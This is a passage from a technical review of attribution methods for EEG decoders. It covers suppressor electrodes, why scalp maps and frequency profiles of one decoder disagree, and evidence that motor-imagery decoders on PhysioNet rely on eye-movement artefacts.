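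The noise probably creates suppressor channels, since it passes through the same head model as the signal and reaches many electrodes at once, but attribution to these channels cannot lower the scores. Volume conduction spreads some of the planted signal to every electrode, so in the time and frequency tasks, attribution to any electrode counts as correct if the timing is right.

Wilming and colleagues built a linear benchmark that penalises attribution methods for crediting suppressors. It reuses the 8 × 8 layout from Haufe and colleagues' simulation, in which one corner holds only the class signal and another only the distractor. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 examples for each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regression on them. They then scored how well each attribution method ranked the class-related features above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

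At the highest signal strength, where the classifier was almost always right, the linear pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and FIRM (which measures how the model's average output varies with one feature) scored close to 1. SHAP and LRP reached moderate scores. LIME and methods that shuffle one feature at a time levelled off near 0.6. LRP gave the corner with only the distractor more importance than the corner with only the signal.

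LRP thus ranks near the top on the simulated EEG and in the middle on the linear benchmark, though it may behave the same way in both. The linear benchmark tests whether a method finds features related to the class, and LRP also highlights features that help the decoder cancel noise. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best on this benchmark, but their maps for single examples closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the examples. This suggests that the maps mostly reflect the statistics of the training data, so they would reveal little about why a decoder misread a particular trial.

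### When the planted signal and the removal test disagree

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, tested whether maps that find a planted signal also do well in a removal test. They used artificial single-channel series, each 150 samples long, with a step, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend at a random position in noise. The two classes differed only in the amplitude or the length of this feature. They trained two kinds of network and compared the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

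The maps matched the planted features better for the class with the stronger or longer feature in seven of eight data sets. The removal test gave the other class better scores in six of the eight. Across individual trials, the rank correlation between the removal score and the match to the planted features was weak, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29.

The sine waves of different amplitude are the closest to motor imagery, where the classes also differ in the strength of a rhythm. For one network, a ResNet, the Integrated Gradients maps scored 0.17 for the weak class and 0.26 for the strong class when compared with the planted feature, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When zeros replaced the highlighted samples, the removal score was 0.78 for the weak class, which is excellent, and −0.07 for the strong class, which is slightly worse than an uninformative map would get.

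Both scores have limitations. The removal test has the problems of its masking operator, and comparison with the planted answer assumes that the decoder uses the whole feature. Baer and colleagues note that a network may recognise a step from its edges alone, so a map that marks only the edges can be faithful and still score lower. Baer (2026), describing *xaitimesynth*, a software package that generates such series and records where each feature lies, also warns that the generating process can introduce accidental differences between the classes. The decoder may learn these differences instead, so high accuracy does not prove that it uses the intended signal.

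### Transformers

The 2023 comparison used an ordinary convolutional network, but its recommendations have since been applied more widely than its evidence supports. Širca and colleagues cite it to justify using AttnLRP and gradient × input on EEG foundation models. The comparison tested LRP with the $\varepsilon$-rule on a ReLU network, and did not cover the additional rules for attention that AttnLRP relies on.

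Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026), in *EEG-PRISM*, used simulated EEG to test explanations of transformers. They generated 400 five-second trials with SEREEGA. The class determined the frequency band (1–8, 8–12, 13–30 or 30–100 Hz), and the source was placed at random in the brain. They trained EEGNet, a second small network and three pretrained models, LaBraM, CBraMod and LUNA. All five classified the trials almost perfectly.

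Their method converts an ordinary attribution map into scores for frequencies or for sources in the brain. If the voltages are a linear mixture $x_j = \sum_i W_{ji} z_i$ of components $z_i$, then component $i$ receives

$$R^z_i = z_i \sum_j W_{ji}\,\frac{R_j}{x_j} .$$

For frequencies, this is the Fourier layer of Vielhaben and colleagues. For sources, $W$ comes from a head model, and the standard algorithm sLORETA estimates the source activity $z$ from the voltages.

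The planted frequency band scored highest in 94% to 100% of trials for every model and attribution method. The scores pointed to the correct brain region, out of five, in 60% to 69% of trials, compared with 20% by chance. The average location error was about 3 cm. Integrated Gradients on LaBraM did best.

Both results come largely from the factor $z_i$, which does not depend on the decoder. Shama and colleagues mention no background noise in the simulated trials. If there was none, the planted band was nearly the only one with any amplitude, and any method that multiplies by amplitude would have to score it highest. sLORETA alone should also place the strongest activity near the true source, whatever the network does. An untrained network might therefore have scored almost as well, but they report no test of one. The experiment shows that the conversion into frequencies and sources works,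 but it is weak evidence that the scores reflect what the transformers use.

The missing control is harder to design for a foundation model than for EEGNet, because a foundation model is first pretrained and then fine-tuned. Širca and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the output of each block of REVE and NeuroRVQ, and found that the early blocks already carried information about the task before fine-tuning, which mainly changed the later blocks. Randomising only the later blocks may leave a map similar because the early blocks still select the same parts of the signal, as Binder and colleagues showed for images. Comparing the fine-tuned model's map with that of a fully random model tests whether the map depends on training. Testing whether it depends on the task also requires a comparison with the pretrained model before fine-tuning, with only a new classifier trained on top.

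## Why spatial and spectral explanations of one decoder disagree

A scalp map and a frequency profile of the same decoder can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. An electrode can look vital while the only rhythm it records looks irrelevant. Researchers often publish the two figures side by side, and readers tend to combine them. For example, readers may take a bright C3 on the map and a high value at 10 Hz in the profile to mean that the decoder uses the mu rhythm over the motor cortex, which doesn't necessarily follow.

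### Two interventions on one decoder

Let electrode 1 record $x_1 = z + d$ and electrode 2 record $x_2 = d$, where $z$ is a 10 Hz rhythm with a variance of 1 and $d$ is a 6 Hz rhythm with a variance of 4. This is the heartbeat example with a rhythm in place of the heartbeat. The decoder subtracts one electrode from the other and outputs the mean power of the difference over a one-second segment with $T$ samples:

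$$f(X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (x_{1t} - x_{2t})^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t^2 = 1 .$$

We can test the electrodes by replacing their signals with zeros, one at a time. Without electrode 2, the decoder receives $z + d$, and its output rises to 1 + 4 = 5. Without electrode 1, it receives $-d$, and the output is 4. Zeroing electrode 2 changes the output most, although $z$ never reaches that electrode.

One can test the frequencies by filtering both electrodes at once. Removing 10 Hz lowers the output to 0. Removing 6 Hz leaves $z$ at electrode 1 and nothing at electrode 2, so the output stays at 1. The 6 Hz rhythm, which is all that electrode 2 records, therefore looks irrelevant.

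Each result correctly describes the effect of its own intervention. Zeroing electrode 2 removes one copy of $d$ and leaves the copy at electrode 1 uncancelled. The filter removes both copies, so the subtraction is no longer needed. The decoder depends on the 6 Hz activity being equal at the two electrodes, which neither a score per electrode nor a score per frequency can express. The output is wrong by a factor of five if electrode 2 falls off, but it doesn't change if the person becomes drowsy and the 6 Hz rhythm doubles at both electrodes.

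### The same decoder under gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to the voltages is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{1t}} = \frac{2 z_t}{T}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{2t}} = -\frac{2 z_t}{T} .$$

The attribution map oscillates at 10 Hz at both electrodes, so its spectrum peaks at the right frequency but its sum over time is zero. Taking absolute values before summing gives both electrodes the same score, which matches the equal magnitudes of their filter weights (1 and −1), but it doubles the map's frequency to 20 Hz.

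Gradient × input summed over time gives 2 for electrode 1 and 0 for electrode 2. For any decoder that outputs the mean power of a filtered signal $w^\top x$, with channels that average to zero, the score of electrode $i$ is

$$\sum_t x_{it}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{it}} = 2\,w_i\,(\Sigma_x w)_i = 2\,\sigma_{\hat s}^2\; w_i a_i ,$$

which is the product of filter and pattern, multiplied by twice the variance of the filtered signal. The filter is (1, −1) and the pattern (1, 0), so the suppressor electrode gets nothing. If one takes absolute values before summing, the scores become about 3.5 and 3.2, and electrode 2 looks almost as important as electrode 1.

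| Method | Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 | Frequency marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (change in output caused by the part's presence) | −3 | −4 | 10 Hz |
| Signed gradient, summed over time | 0 | 0 | 10 Hz |
| Absolute gradient, summed over time | 1.8 | 1.8 | 20 Hz |
| Gradient × input, with a Fourier layer for the frequencies | 2 | 0 | 10 Hz |

The signed gradient's scalp map is empty because it sums the gradient over time, which gives the Fourier coefficient at 0 Hz, where a decoder of rhythms has no sensitivity. The frequency profile shows the gradient at all other frequencies. This probably explains why the signed gradient scored close to zero on electrodes and highest of all on frequencies in the AIM tests of Hsieh and colleagues. The electrode score varied by only .002 across data sets and decoders, even though the data sets included error responses, which have a fixed waveform. This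 is consistent with the explanation, because a decoder whose temporal filters block 0 Hz has a gradient that sums to about zero whatever the waveform.

AIM favoured SmoothGrad-squared for electrodes and the signed gradient for frequencies, and someone who follows both recommendations draws the two figures with different methods. They are closer than they look. By Parseval's theorem, the squared gradient summed over time equals the squared magnitudes of its Fourier coefficients summed over frequencies, apart from a constant:

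$$\sum_t g_{it}^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k |G_{ik}|^2 .$$

Apart from the smoothing, a scalp map of squared gradients and a frequency profile of squared magnitudes are the row and column sums of one table with entries $|G_{ik}|^2$. This holds only if the entries are squared before they are summed over electrodes. In the worked decoder, the gradients at the two electrodes are exact opposites, so summing them first would also erase the 10 Hz peak.

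### Other ways for the maps to part

The two maps in the example disagree because the order of summing determines what cancels, and because an intervention can change one electrode or all of them. At least four other causes have a similar effect. The two maps may use different baselines, the decoder may use different frequency bands at different electrodes, neighbouring electrodes may duplicate each other, and averaging may blur one map more than the other.

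Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a score, as it did for C3 in the motor imagery example. Suppose $z$ has a variance of 4 at rest and 1 during imagined movement. With zeros as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives electrode 1 a score of +1. If the frequency profile uses the resting signal as its baseline instead, 10 Hz gets −3. The electrode then looks like evidence for a high output on the scalp map, while the only rhythm behind that output looks like evidence against it in the frequency profile. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison on images in which changing from a zero to a mean baseline reversed the sign of most attributions.

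A removed signal's score also depends on what replaces it. Replacing electrode 2's signal with its recording from another trial gives the two 6 Hz rhythms unrelated phases, and the output rises from 1 to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. Replacing it with zeros raises the output only to 5, half the increase. Wilming and colleagues derived the same factor of two for their linear decoder, where shuffling the suppressor across trials gives it exactly twice the credit of setting it to zero. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, describes the opposite risk, that regions whose values match a constant baseline receive low scores even when they matter. In EEG, this affects an electrode close to the reference, whose signal is already nearly zero.

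A decoder can also pair particular electrodes with particular bands. Suppose one decoder adds the 10 Hz power at C3 to the 20 Hz power at C4, and another adds the 20 Hz power at C3 to the 10 Hz power at C4. If all four powers are equal, both decoders have the same scalp map and the same frequency profile, so a reader with only those two figures can't tell which pairs a decoder uses. EEGNet can learn such pairs easily, since each of its spatial filters works on the output of one temporal filter.

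Redundant electrodes produce the reverse of the worked example. Suppose two neighbouring electrodes record the same 10 Hz rhythm, and the decoder outputs the larger of their two powers, as a max-pooling layer might. Zeroing either electrode alone doesn't change the output, so the scalp map is flat. Filtering 10 Hz out of both reduces the output to zero, so the frequency profile has a clear peak. Volume conduction makes this situation common in EEG. A flat scalp map beside a sharp frequency profile is therefore weak evidence that a decoder uses the whole head.

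Averaging over trials or people blurs whatever varies among them. If the relevant rhythm is at C3 in everyone but its frequency varies between people from 9 to 12 Hz, the average scalp map is sharp and the average spectral profile is broad. If a decoder uses 10 Hz at C3 for one class and 10 Hz at C4 for the other, averaging over both classes gives a sharp spectral profile and a scalp map with two peaks that never occur together. These differences in sharpness come from the averaging, because the decoder is equally selective in both cases.

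### Scoring electrodes and bands together

An obvious remedy is to score every combination of electrode and band. One way is to put a Fourier layer in front of the decoder for each electrode, compute Integrated Gradients from a single baseline, and add up the scores within each band. This yields a table $R_{ib}$, from which the scalp map and the frequency profile follow as sums:

$$s_i = \sum_b R_{ib}, \qquad q_b = \sum_i R_{ib}, \qquad \sum_i s_i = \sum_b q_b = f(X) - f(X') .$$

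Kechris and colleagues prove that the scores keep the same total for any invertible transform of the voltages.

Ma and Wang instead build their table by filtering one band out of one electrode at a time, and the two procedures give quite different results for the worked decoder. The last column shows the magnitude of the gradient's Fourier coefficients, scaled so that the largest is 1.

| Electrode and band | One combination removed | Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | Gradient magnitude |
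|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode 1, 6 Hz | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Electrode 1, 10 Hz | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Electrode 2, 6 Hz | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Electrode 2, 10 Hz | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any of these tables would distinguish the two decoders that pair C3 and C4 with different bands. The Integrated Gradients table also makes the scalp map (1, 0) agree with the frequency profile, because both now use the same baseline and scores. In the gradient table, magnitudes are taken after the Fourier transform, so values don't cancel over time and frequencies don't double.

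The tables still differ on the suppressor. Removing one electrode-band combination at a time shows that the decoder depends on the 6 Hz signal at both electrodes, but the scores aren't additive. The two 6 Hz entries sum to −8, while removing 6 Hz everywhere has an effect of 0. Integrated Gradients scores do add up correctly, but electrode 2 gets zero in both bands, the same as an electrode the decoder ignores. The gradient is nonzero for 10 Hz at electrode 2, where there is no 10 Hz signal. That entry correctly reflects sensitivity, since 10 Hz activity there would change the output, but a reader could easily mistake it for a rhythm in the recording.

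Expanding the square shows what the tables lack. With $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for the mean over time, the 6 Hz part of the output is

$$\langle d^2\rangle - 2\langle d \cdot d\rangle + \langle d^2\rangle = 4 - 8 + 4 = 0 .$$

Each electrode contributes 4 by itself, and their interaction contributes −8. Removal charges the whole interaction to whichever electrode one removes, which gives 4 − 8 = −4. Integrated Gradients splits it equally, which gives 4 − 4 = 0. One can measure the interaction directly by also removing both 6 Hz signals together:

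$$f(X) - f(X_{\setminus 1}) - f(X_{\setminus 2}) + f(X_{\setminus 1,2}) = 1 - 5 - 5 + 1 = -8 .$$

In this decoder, a large negative value between two electrodes in the same band indicates noise cancellation. Redundant electrodes can also produce a negative value. In the max-pooling example, the same formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, although both single scores are zero. The formula therefore finds pairs of electrodes whose effects depend on each other, and the single scores help distinguish cancellation from redundancy.

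Testing every pair takes a lot of computation. A cap with 64 electrodes and five frequency bands gives 320 electrode-band combinations and 51,040 pairs of them, and each pair requires a forward pass for every trial. Restricting the search to pairs within the same band leaves 10,080. Testing only the pairs that seem suspicious on physiological grounds, such as forehead and central electrodes in the low bands, takes even less computation but can find only what one already expected.

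Averaging can also distort a table of electrode-band pairs, so one has to compute the table per trial, or at least per person and class, before averaging. The band profile can also mislead when a weak score is spread over many electrodes. Ma and Wang mapped scores for the foundation model CBraMod, which separated people with depression from healthy controls. For the healthy class, alpha scores were concentrated at the back of the head, while gamma scores were diffuse and fairly strong, which Ma and Wang suspect reflects muscle activity and small eye movements. Summed over 19 electrodes, a diffuse band like this can outrank a rhythm that the decoder takes from two or three. A joint map of electrodes and bands shows which scores are diffuse and which are concentrated.

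### Learning one mask for all combinations

Testing combinations one at a time ignores how they work together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain*, replaced it with an optimisation. Let $\tilde X$ be the Fourier coefficients of a trial and $M$ a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each electrode and band. A small network produces replacement coefficients $V$, and the decoder receives

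$$\hat X = M \odot \tilde X + (1 - M) \odot V ,$$

transformed back into voltages. The procedure adjusts $M$ and the small network to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(\hat X), f(X)\big) + \lVert M\rVert_1 + \lVert V\rVert_1 + \lambda L_{\text{dist}} .$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ preserves the prediction, the penalty on $M$ makes the mask keep as little as possible, and the penalty on $V$ stops the replacement from copying the trial. The last term draws the replacement towards recordings from the most similar training participant, so that the decoder receives plausible inputs.

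Wang and colleagues tested the method on three decoders that distinguish positive from negative emotion in two-second segments from 15 people. They split the channel-band combinations into halves by average mask value and set one half to zero. EEGNet's accuracy was 0.849 without the low-scoring half and 0.485, about chance, without the high-scoring half. They then scored the combinations one at a time with an older method, easyPEASI, which replaces one band in one channel with random noise. Removing the half that easyPEASI ranked highest made little difference in any of the three decoders.

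The result is good evidence that removing components one at a time misses much of what a decoder uses jointly. However, the comparison favours the learned mask, which was trained to preserve predictions while many components were removed together, because the test also removes half of them together. The frequency resolution is also coarse, since the mask has only ten elements along a spectrum that runs to the sampling rate of 200 Hz. If they divide it evenly, each element covers 20 Hz, and theta, alpha and part of beta would share one score.

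A mask can also preserve the decoder's output without preserving its computation. In the worked decoder, with zeros replacing the masked signal, keeping only 10 Hz at electrode 1 preserves the output of 1 with a penalty of 1. Keeping only 6 Hz at electrode 1, at half strength, also gives an output of $0.5^2 \times 4 = 1$, but with a penalty of 0.5. The mask with the lowest penalty therefore highlights the rhythm that the decoder cancels. A classifier with several outputs leaves less room for such solutions, but the objective doesn't exclude them. Removing 6 Hz at electrode 1 from the intact trial would expose the error, because the output would rise to 5 instead of falling.

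In Wang and colleagues' tests, removing the low-scoring half left accuracy at 0.849 when they used the average mask but 0.726 when they used each trial's own mask, so the individual masks were noisier and the average was the better guide. However, the average map differed between people the decoder had seen in training and people it had not, so a single average over both groups would hide that difference. In some of the unseen people, removing the low-scoring half even improved accuracy.

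### Disagreement between explainers

Conflicts of this kind are common outside EEG. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four data sets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% had run into such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. A deletion test doesn't settle which method is best, because *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows, with examples and in theory, that the resulting ranking is highly sensitive to the value that replaces the removed features.

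Whether a time map and a frequency map appear to describe different features also depends on the attribution method. On one network, the uncertainty test of Rezaei and colleagues flagged 76% of the DeepLIFT maps, 40% of the Integrated Gradients maps, 8% of the gradient × input maps and none of the plain gradient maps. They attribute the difference between the two domains to what is deleted in each. Deleting a few consecutive samples destroys a short shape but barely alters a long wave, while deleting one frequency does the reverse.

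In Ma and Wang's tests of foundation models, agreement between attribution methods varied widely from model to model on a single EEG task, detecting abnormal hospital recordings. For CBraMod, four of the six methods picked the same five channels for the abnormal class, and KernelSHAP picked four of those channels. For LaBraM, a method's average rank correlation with the others was only 0.17 to 0.31. These figures apparently come from one person per class, so they are little evidence of how people differ.

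They regard consistency between methods as moderate evidence that an explanation is reliable, but their own results cast doubt on this. For BIOT on the abnormal class, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (a variant that averages gradients over sampled baselines), KernelSHAP and LIME had average correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 with the other methods. But their correlations with the measured effect of masking each channel were 0.09, −0.02, −0.02 and 0.27, respectively. Gradient methods do many of the same calculations, and several methods may share a baseline, so their agreement can reflect common assumptions.

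Even two forms of occlusion can rank channels differently. The framework sums a channel's occlusion scores over time patches, while the check replaces the whole channel with its mean. For the normal class, the two rankings correlated at 0.991 for the foundation model EEGMamba and at −0.412 for BIOT, though the negative value is not statistically significant. Ma and Wang suggest that BIOT may have learned the task less well. Another possibility is that BIOT can make up for one missing patch from its neighbours but not for a missing channel, which would be the redundancy problem along the time axis.

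The evidence is thinner for attributions over time. Four of the five models had at most nine patches to rank, and three had only five. For EEGMamba, KernelSHAP had a correlation of 1.000 with the masking effect, while LIME had −0.300 and occlusion −0.400. Five patches have only 120 possible orderings, so a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of matching perfectly. The published significance level of $p < 0.001$ for this result is therefore too optimistic, especially with 30 combinations of model and method.

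Sarpong and Commey propose three checks, in order, before calling a disagreement substantive. The first is whether both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The second compares their baselines and how they treat absent features, and the third measures each method's approximation error. A scalp map and a frequency profile fail the first check because the map's features are electrodes and the profile's are frequency bands. They are comparable only if both are sums over the same table of attributions by electrode and band, computed for one output and one baseline.

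Some conflict will remain after that. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem that no attribution method can be linear, complete and, in a certain sense, faithful at once. In the worked decoder, for example, Integrated Gradients accounts for the output exactly but gives the suppressor electrode a score of zero, while removal finds the suppressor but produces scores that sum to −7 for an output of 1. An engineer checking which electrode must not fail needs the removal scores, while someone studying which rhythm sets the decoder's output should filter all electrodes at once.

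## Motor imagery: what attributions found decoders relying on

Given the physiology of imagined hand movements, a decoder should compare C3 with C4 somewhere between 8 and 30 Hz. Some published attribution maps show this, including those of Cortical-SSM. Other studies found relevance at the forehead, temples and back of the head, sometimes more than at C3 and C4.

Most of this evidence comes from the EEG Motor Movement/Imagery Dataset in the public archive PhysioNet. It contains 64-channel EEG from 109 people who opened and closed the fist on the same side as a target on a screen, or imagined doing so. *Research on Event-Related Desynchronization of Motor Imagery and Movement* (2025) describes a protocol of this kind, in which a vertical line stayed at the edge of the screen for four seconds before the screen went blank. The experimenters asked people to avoid blinking and large body movements,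 but the description mentions no request to keep the eyes still. People who look at the line turn their eyes left in left-hand trials and right in right-hand trials. A decoder can then identify the class from the voltages at the sides of the head, whether or not the person imagines anything.

### What eye movements alone can decode

*Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) shows that a decoder can identify handwritten letters from eye movements. In an earlier experiment, people wrote letters in adjacent boxes, so the horizontal position of their eyes predicted the letter. The original decoder used ten independent components of the EEG, but the one that tracked horizontal eye movement gave 85.6% accuracy by itself. In a second test, the decoder was trained on the letter L only from the first word and tested on L in the second, where it appeared in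 a different position. It did no better than chance, although the hand made the same movement.

Eye activity can differ between classes in imagery data too. *Human-AI Teaming Using Large Language Models* (2025), which tested a chatbot as an assistant for BCI research, examined a widely used motor imagery data set. It found large deflections in the eye channels, particularly for imagined tongue and foot movements, and suggested that participants may have moved their eyes in the first second of the trial. The average voltages at C3 and C4 differed only slightly between imagined left- and right-hand movements, as expected for rhythms without a fixed phase.

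### LaBraM on left and right fists

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues first checked AttnLRP on a signal whose location was known. Each heartbeat leaves an electrical trace in the EEG, strongest at the electrodes nearest the heart. They fine-tuned LaBraM to mark the 20 milliseconds around each heartbeat in recordings made during a virtual reality experience. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, and in all five training runs the relevance was concentrated at Iz, the electrode of that cap closest to the heart. AttnLRP passed the test, but it was an easy one because the signal had a single strong source in a predictable place. They did not compare the relevance map with that of an untrained network.

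For the PhysioNet data they pooled real and imagined fist movements and tested the decoder on people it had not seen. They trained LaBraM in three ways, with five runs each: fine-tuning the whole pretrained model, training only a new classifier on top of it, and training the same architecture from scratch. The last two methods stayed at chance. Fine-tuning averaged 62.5% balanced accuracy, but two runs were above 70% and three were near chance. A conventional classifier based on common spatial patterns reached 57.6%.

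The maps of the failed runs peaked over the eyes. In the successful runs, most relevance was on frontal and temporal electrodes, with more on one side of the head than the other. Over all 15 runs, eleven electrodes stood out from the background. Seven were on the forehead (Fp1, Fpz, Fp2, AF3, AF4, AF7 and AF8), and the others were F5, F7, F8 and T9. Neither C3 nor C4 was among them. The significance tests treat the electrodes as independent, but volume conduction makes their signals dependent, so the p-values are too small. That would not explain the absence of C3 and C4.

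Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. They suggest that the failed runs learned a shortcut from eye artefacts that did not carry over to new people. But the target was on the same side for everyone, so if most people glanced at it, a decoder that relied on their gaze should have worked on new people too. The forehead maps fit better with a decoder that had memorised blinks and other large eye signals in its training data.

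In the successful runs, the decoders seem more likely to have learned a shortcut that works. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues note that the outermost temporal electrodes lie closer to the parts of motor cortex linked to eye movements than to the hand area, so even the good decoders may use neural activity related to eye movement. More simply, they may use the voltage of the eyeballs themselves.

In a follow-up ablation, they trained 20 new models without ten of the electrodes (T9, T7, FT7, FC5, C5 and their counterparts on the right), 20 on only those ten, and 20 on all electrodes.

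| Electrodes available | Mean balanced accuracy | Mean area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.4% | 0.725 |
| Only the ten at the sides | 63.5% | 0.688 |
| All except those ten | 58.4% | 0.612 |

The median run fell from 73.6% with all electrodes to 53.0% without the ten ($p = 0.028$). C3 and C4, the classic motor electrodes, were still available, but the typical run learned almost nothing from them that worked for new people. However, C5 and C6 are next to C3 and C4, and FC5 and FC6 are close, so removing the ten also removed part of the hand rhythm. No control removed ten other electrodes. And because the models were trained anew, the result concerns what LaBraM can learn from these electrodes, which may not be what the first five runs used.

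Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues also ran a removal test on the best of the five runs, replacing the most relevant channels over ten steps and averaging the change in the model's output. The average change was 0.804 when AttnLRP ranked the channels separately for each trial, 0.340 for gradient × input and 0.052 for a random order. For AttnLRP it fell to 0.393 when they used one ranking for all trials, taken from the aggregated scalp map, so a published average map explains single trials much less well than their own maps do. They replaced channels with the mean over all channels, which is zero with a common average reference, so the test has the known bias of zero masking. They did not run the test on the failed models, whose forehead maps are the main evidence for the Clever Hans claim.

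The sign reversals between LaBraM's training runs matter more for motor imagery than for most tasks, because the expected map is a contrast between C3 and C4. A magnitude map with peaks at both electrodes cannot show whether the decoder uses the difference between hemispheres in the direction physiology predicts.

### Deleting the motor region

Širca and colleagues tested reliance on the motor cortex directly. At test time they zeroed all electrodes in a motor region that ran from T9 across the top of the head to T10 and included the rows just behind on both sides. They separately zeroed a control region covering the forehead and the middle of the back of the head. The table gives the loss in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, for two imagery data sets, the four-class PhysioNet task and the two-class OpenBMI, which was recorded from 54 people at Korea University.

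| Decoder | PhysioNet, motor region | PhysioNet, control region | OpenBMI, motor region | OpenBMI, control region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 2.3 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 1.7 |
| LaBraM | 2.4 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| NeuroRVQ | 2.7 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| REVE | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| CBraMod | 6.5 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 7.3 |
| BrainOmni | 7.2 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

On PhysioNet imagery, every decoder performed worse without the control region than without the motor region. For real movements in the same data set, this was true of three of the six. Širca and colleagues attribute the reversal to eye movements, which an earlier benchmark had identified in these recordings. They left both PhysioNet motor tasks out of their attribution analysis, which was sensible but means that nobody can compare their maps with those of Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues on the same data.

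Širca and colleagues also removed the motor region from the input, instead of setting it to zero, for the four models that accept a varying set of channels. The loss on PhysioNet imagery then shrank to between 0.8 and 2.7 points. Either these decoders hardly needed the electrodes over the motor cortex, or they could find the same rhythm at neighbouring ones. Širca and colleagues give no corresponding figures for the control region.

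The two regions also separate eye signals from hand signals less cleanly than their names suggest. T7 to T10, which the ablation on LaBraM removed as suspected shortcut electrodes, are in the motor region here. F7, F8, FT7 and FT8, where sideways eye movements should be easy to detect, are in neither region. The loss in the control condition could also come from the back of the head, where the target evokes a visual response. The test shows that the decoders use something other than hand rhythms, but eye movement is only one possible source.

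BrainOmni's results are consistent with the suspicion that decoders relied on eye movements. It was the best decoder on PhysioNet imagery, scoring 0.615 against 0.538 for the next best, and the worst of the six on OpenBMI. Its input filter starts at 0.1 Hz, compared with 0.5 Hz for the other models, so it keeps more of the slow voltage shift that a held gaze produces. Širca and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the models differ in many other ways.

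PhysioNet nevertheless remains a standard benchmark for motor imagery. *EEG-PRIME* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 78.5% on it for a new foundation model, compared with 72.5% for LaBraM and 69.5% for EEGNet. Some of that improvement may come from decoding the target's position better.

### Motor channels alone

Another way to test the expected map is to give the decoder only the electrodes recommended on physiological grounds. Rajpura and Meena (2024), in *Towards Optimising EEG Decoding using Post-hoc Explanations and Domain Knowledge*, did this with EEG Conformer, a network that applies two convolutions and then attention. They filtered the signal to 8–30 Hz, trained one model per person on the PhysioNet fist tasks, and kept the 16 people whose models had an accuracy at least 10% above chance.

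Average accuracy was 72.60% with all 64 channels and 70.85% with 21 channels near the motor cortex, a drop of 1.75 points that was not statistically significant. With the 17 channels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, it fell significantly, to 66.63%. The maps of the first two models still looked very different, with only the 21-channel one showing relevance on the side opposite the moving hand.

Rajpura and Meena rightly conclude that accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a decoder. Although the average loss was small, results varied widely between people. One person gained 7.5 points with the motor channels and another lost 11.8. Judging from the accuracies, each person's test set had only about 93 one-second segments, so much of this variation may be noise. The non-significant difference in 16 people also does not show that the two models are equally good.

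The difference between the maps is hard to interpret. A decoder that receives only motor channels has to produce a map over the motor cortex, so the more plausible map follows from the choice of input. The full model's map may be wrong, because Rajpura and Meena refined the Grad-CAM map with guided backpropagation, which was among the worst methods at locating signals in simulated EEG. The channels it picked did worse than the 21 motor channels, which also suggests this, although retraining on selected channels again tests the channels and not the original decoder.

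They also present the spectrum of the signal at the moments that Grad-CAM marked as relevant, and take this as an indirect view of the frequencies the model used. But the plots show the frequencies in the recording at those moments, not which of them the model used. They could show only mu and beta, since the filter had already removed everything outside 8–30 Hz. The two foundation-model studies and the Shapley-value study discussed below scored electrodes and time but not frequencies, so the frequency half of the expected map remains almost untested in these studies.

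### Measuring the distance to the expected map

Judging plausibility by eye is subjective. Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena (2024), in *Quantifying Spatial Domain Explanations in BCI using Earth Mover's Distance*, propose a number instead. They place the electrodes on an 11 × 11 grid, mark the 21 most relevant ones, and calculate how much work it takes to move these marks onto the 21 expected motor electrodes. If $p_i$ is the mass at position $i$ of the first map, $q_j$ the mass at position $j$ of the second, and $C_{ij}$ the distance between them, the earth mover's distance is

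$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_T \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} T_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = p_i, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = q_j ,$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the mass moved from $i$ to $j$. Unlike a count of matching electrodes, the distance takes account of how far off a map is. A map that marks FC3 in place of C3 gets a better value than one that marks AF3 there.

The study compared three classifiers on data from 14 people in the PhysioNet dataset. The simplest computes the covariance matrix of the channels for each trial and assigns the trial to the class with the nearest average matrix, using Riemannian distance, which is suited to such matrices.

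| Classifier | Accuracy with all channels | Distance to the expected map |
|---|---|---|
| Riemannian classifier | 73.63% | 7.16 |
| EEG Conformer | 68.64% | 8.93 |
| EEGNet | 67.02% | 9.29 |

The more accurate the classifier, the closer its map was to the motor cortex. Rajpura and colleagues consider this a sign that the findings are reliable. However, the pattern rests on three classifiers, and they selected the 14 people because the Riemannian classifier worked well on them. They also used Grad-CAM for the two networks but explained the Riemannian classifier by removing electrodes one at a time and keeping those that best separated the classes. Differences in the maps' distance from the motor cortex therefore mix differences between decoders with differences between explanation methods. They suggest that channels outside the motor cortex may reflect artefacts or activity that accompanies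 the task without causing it.

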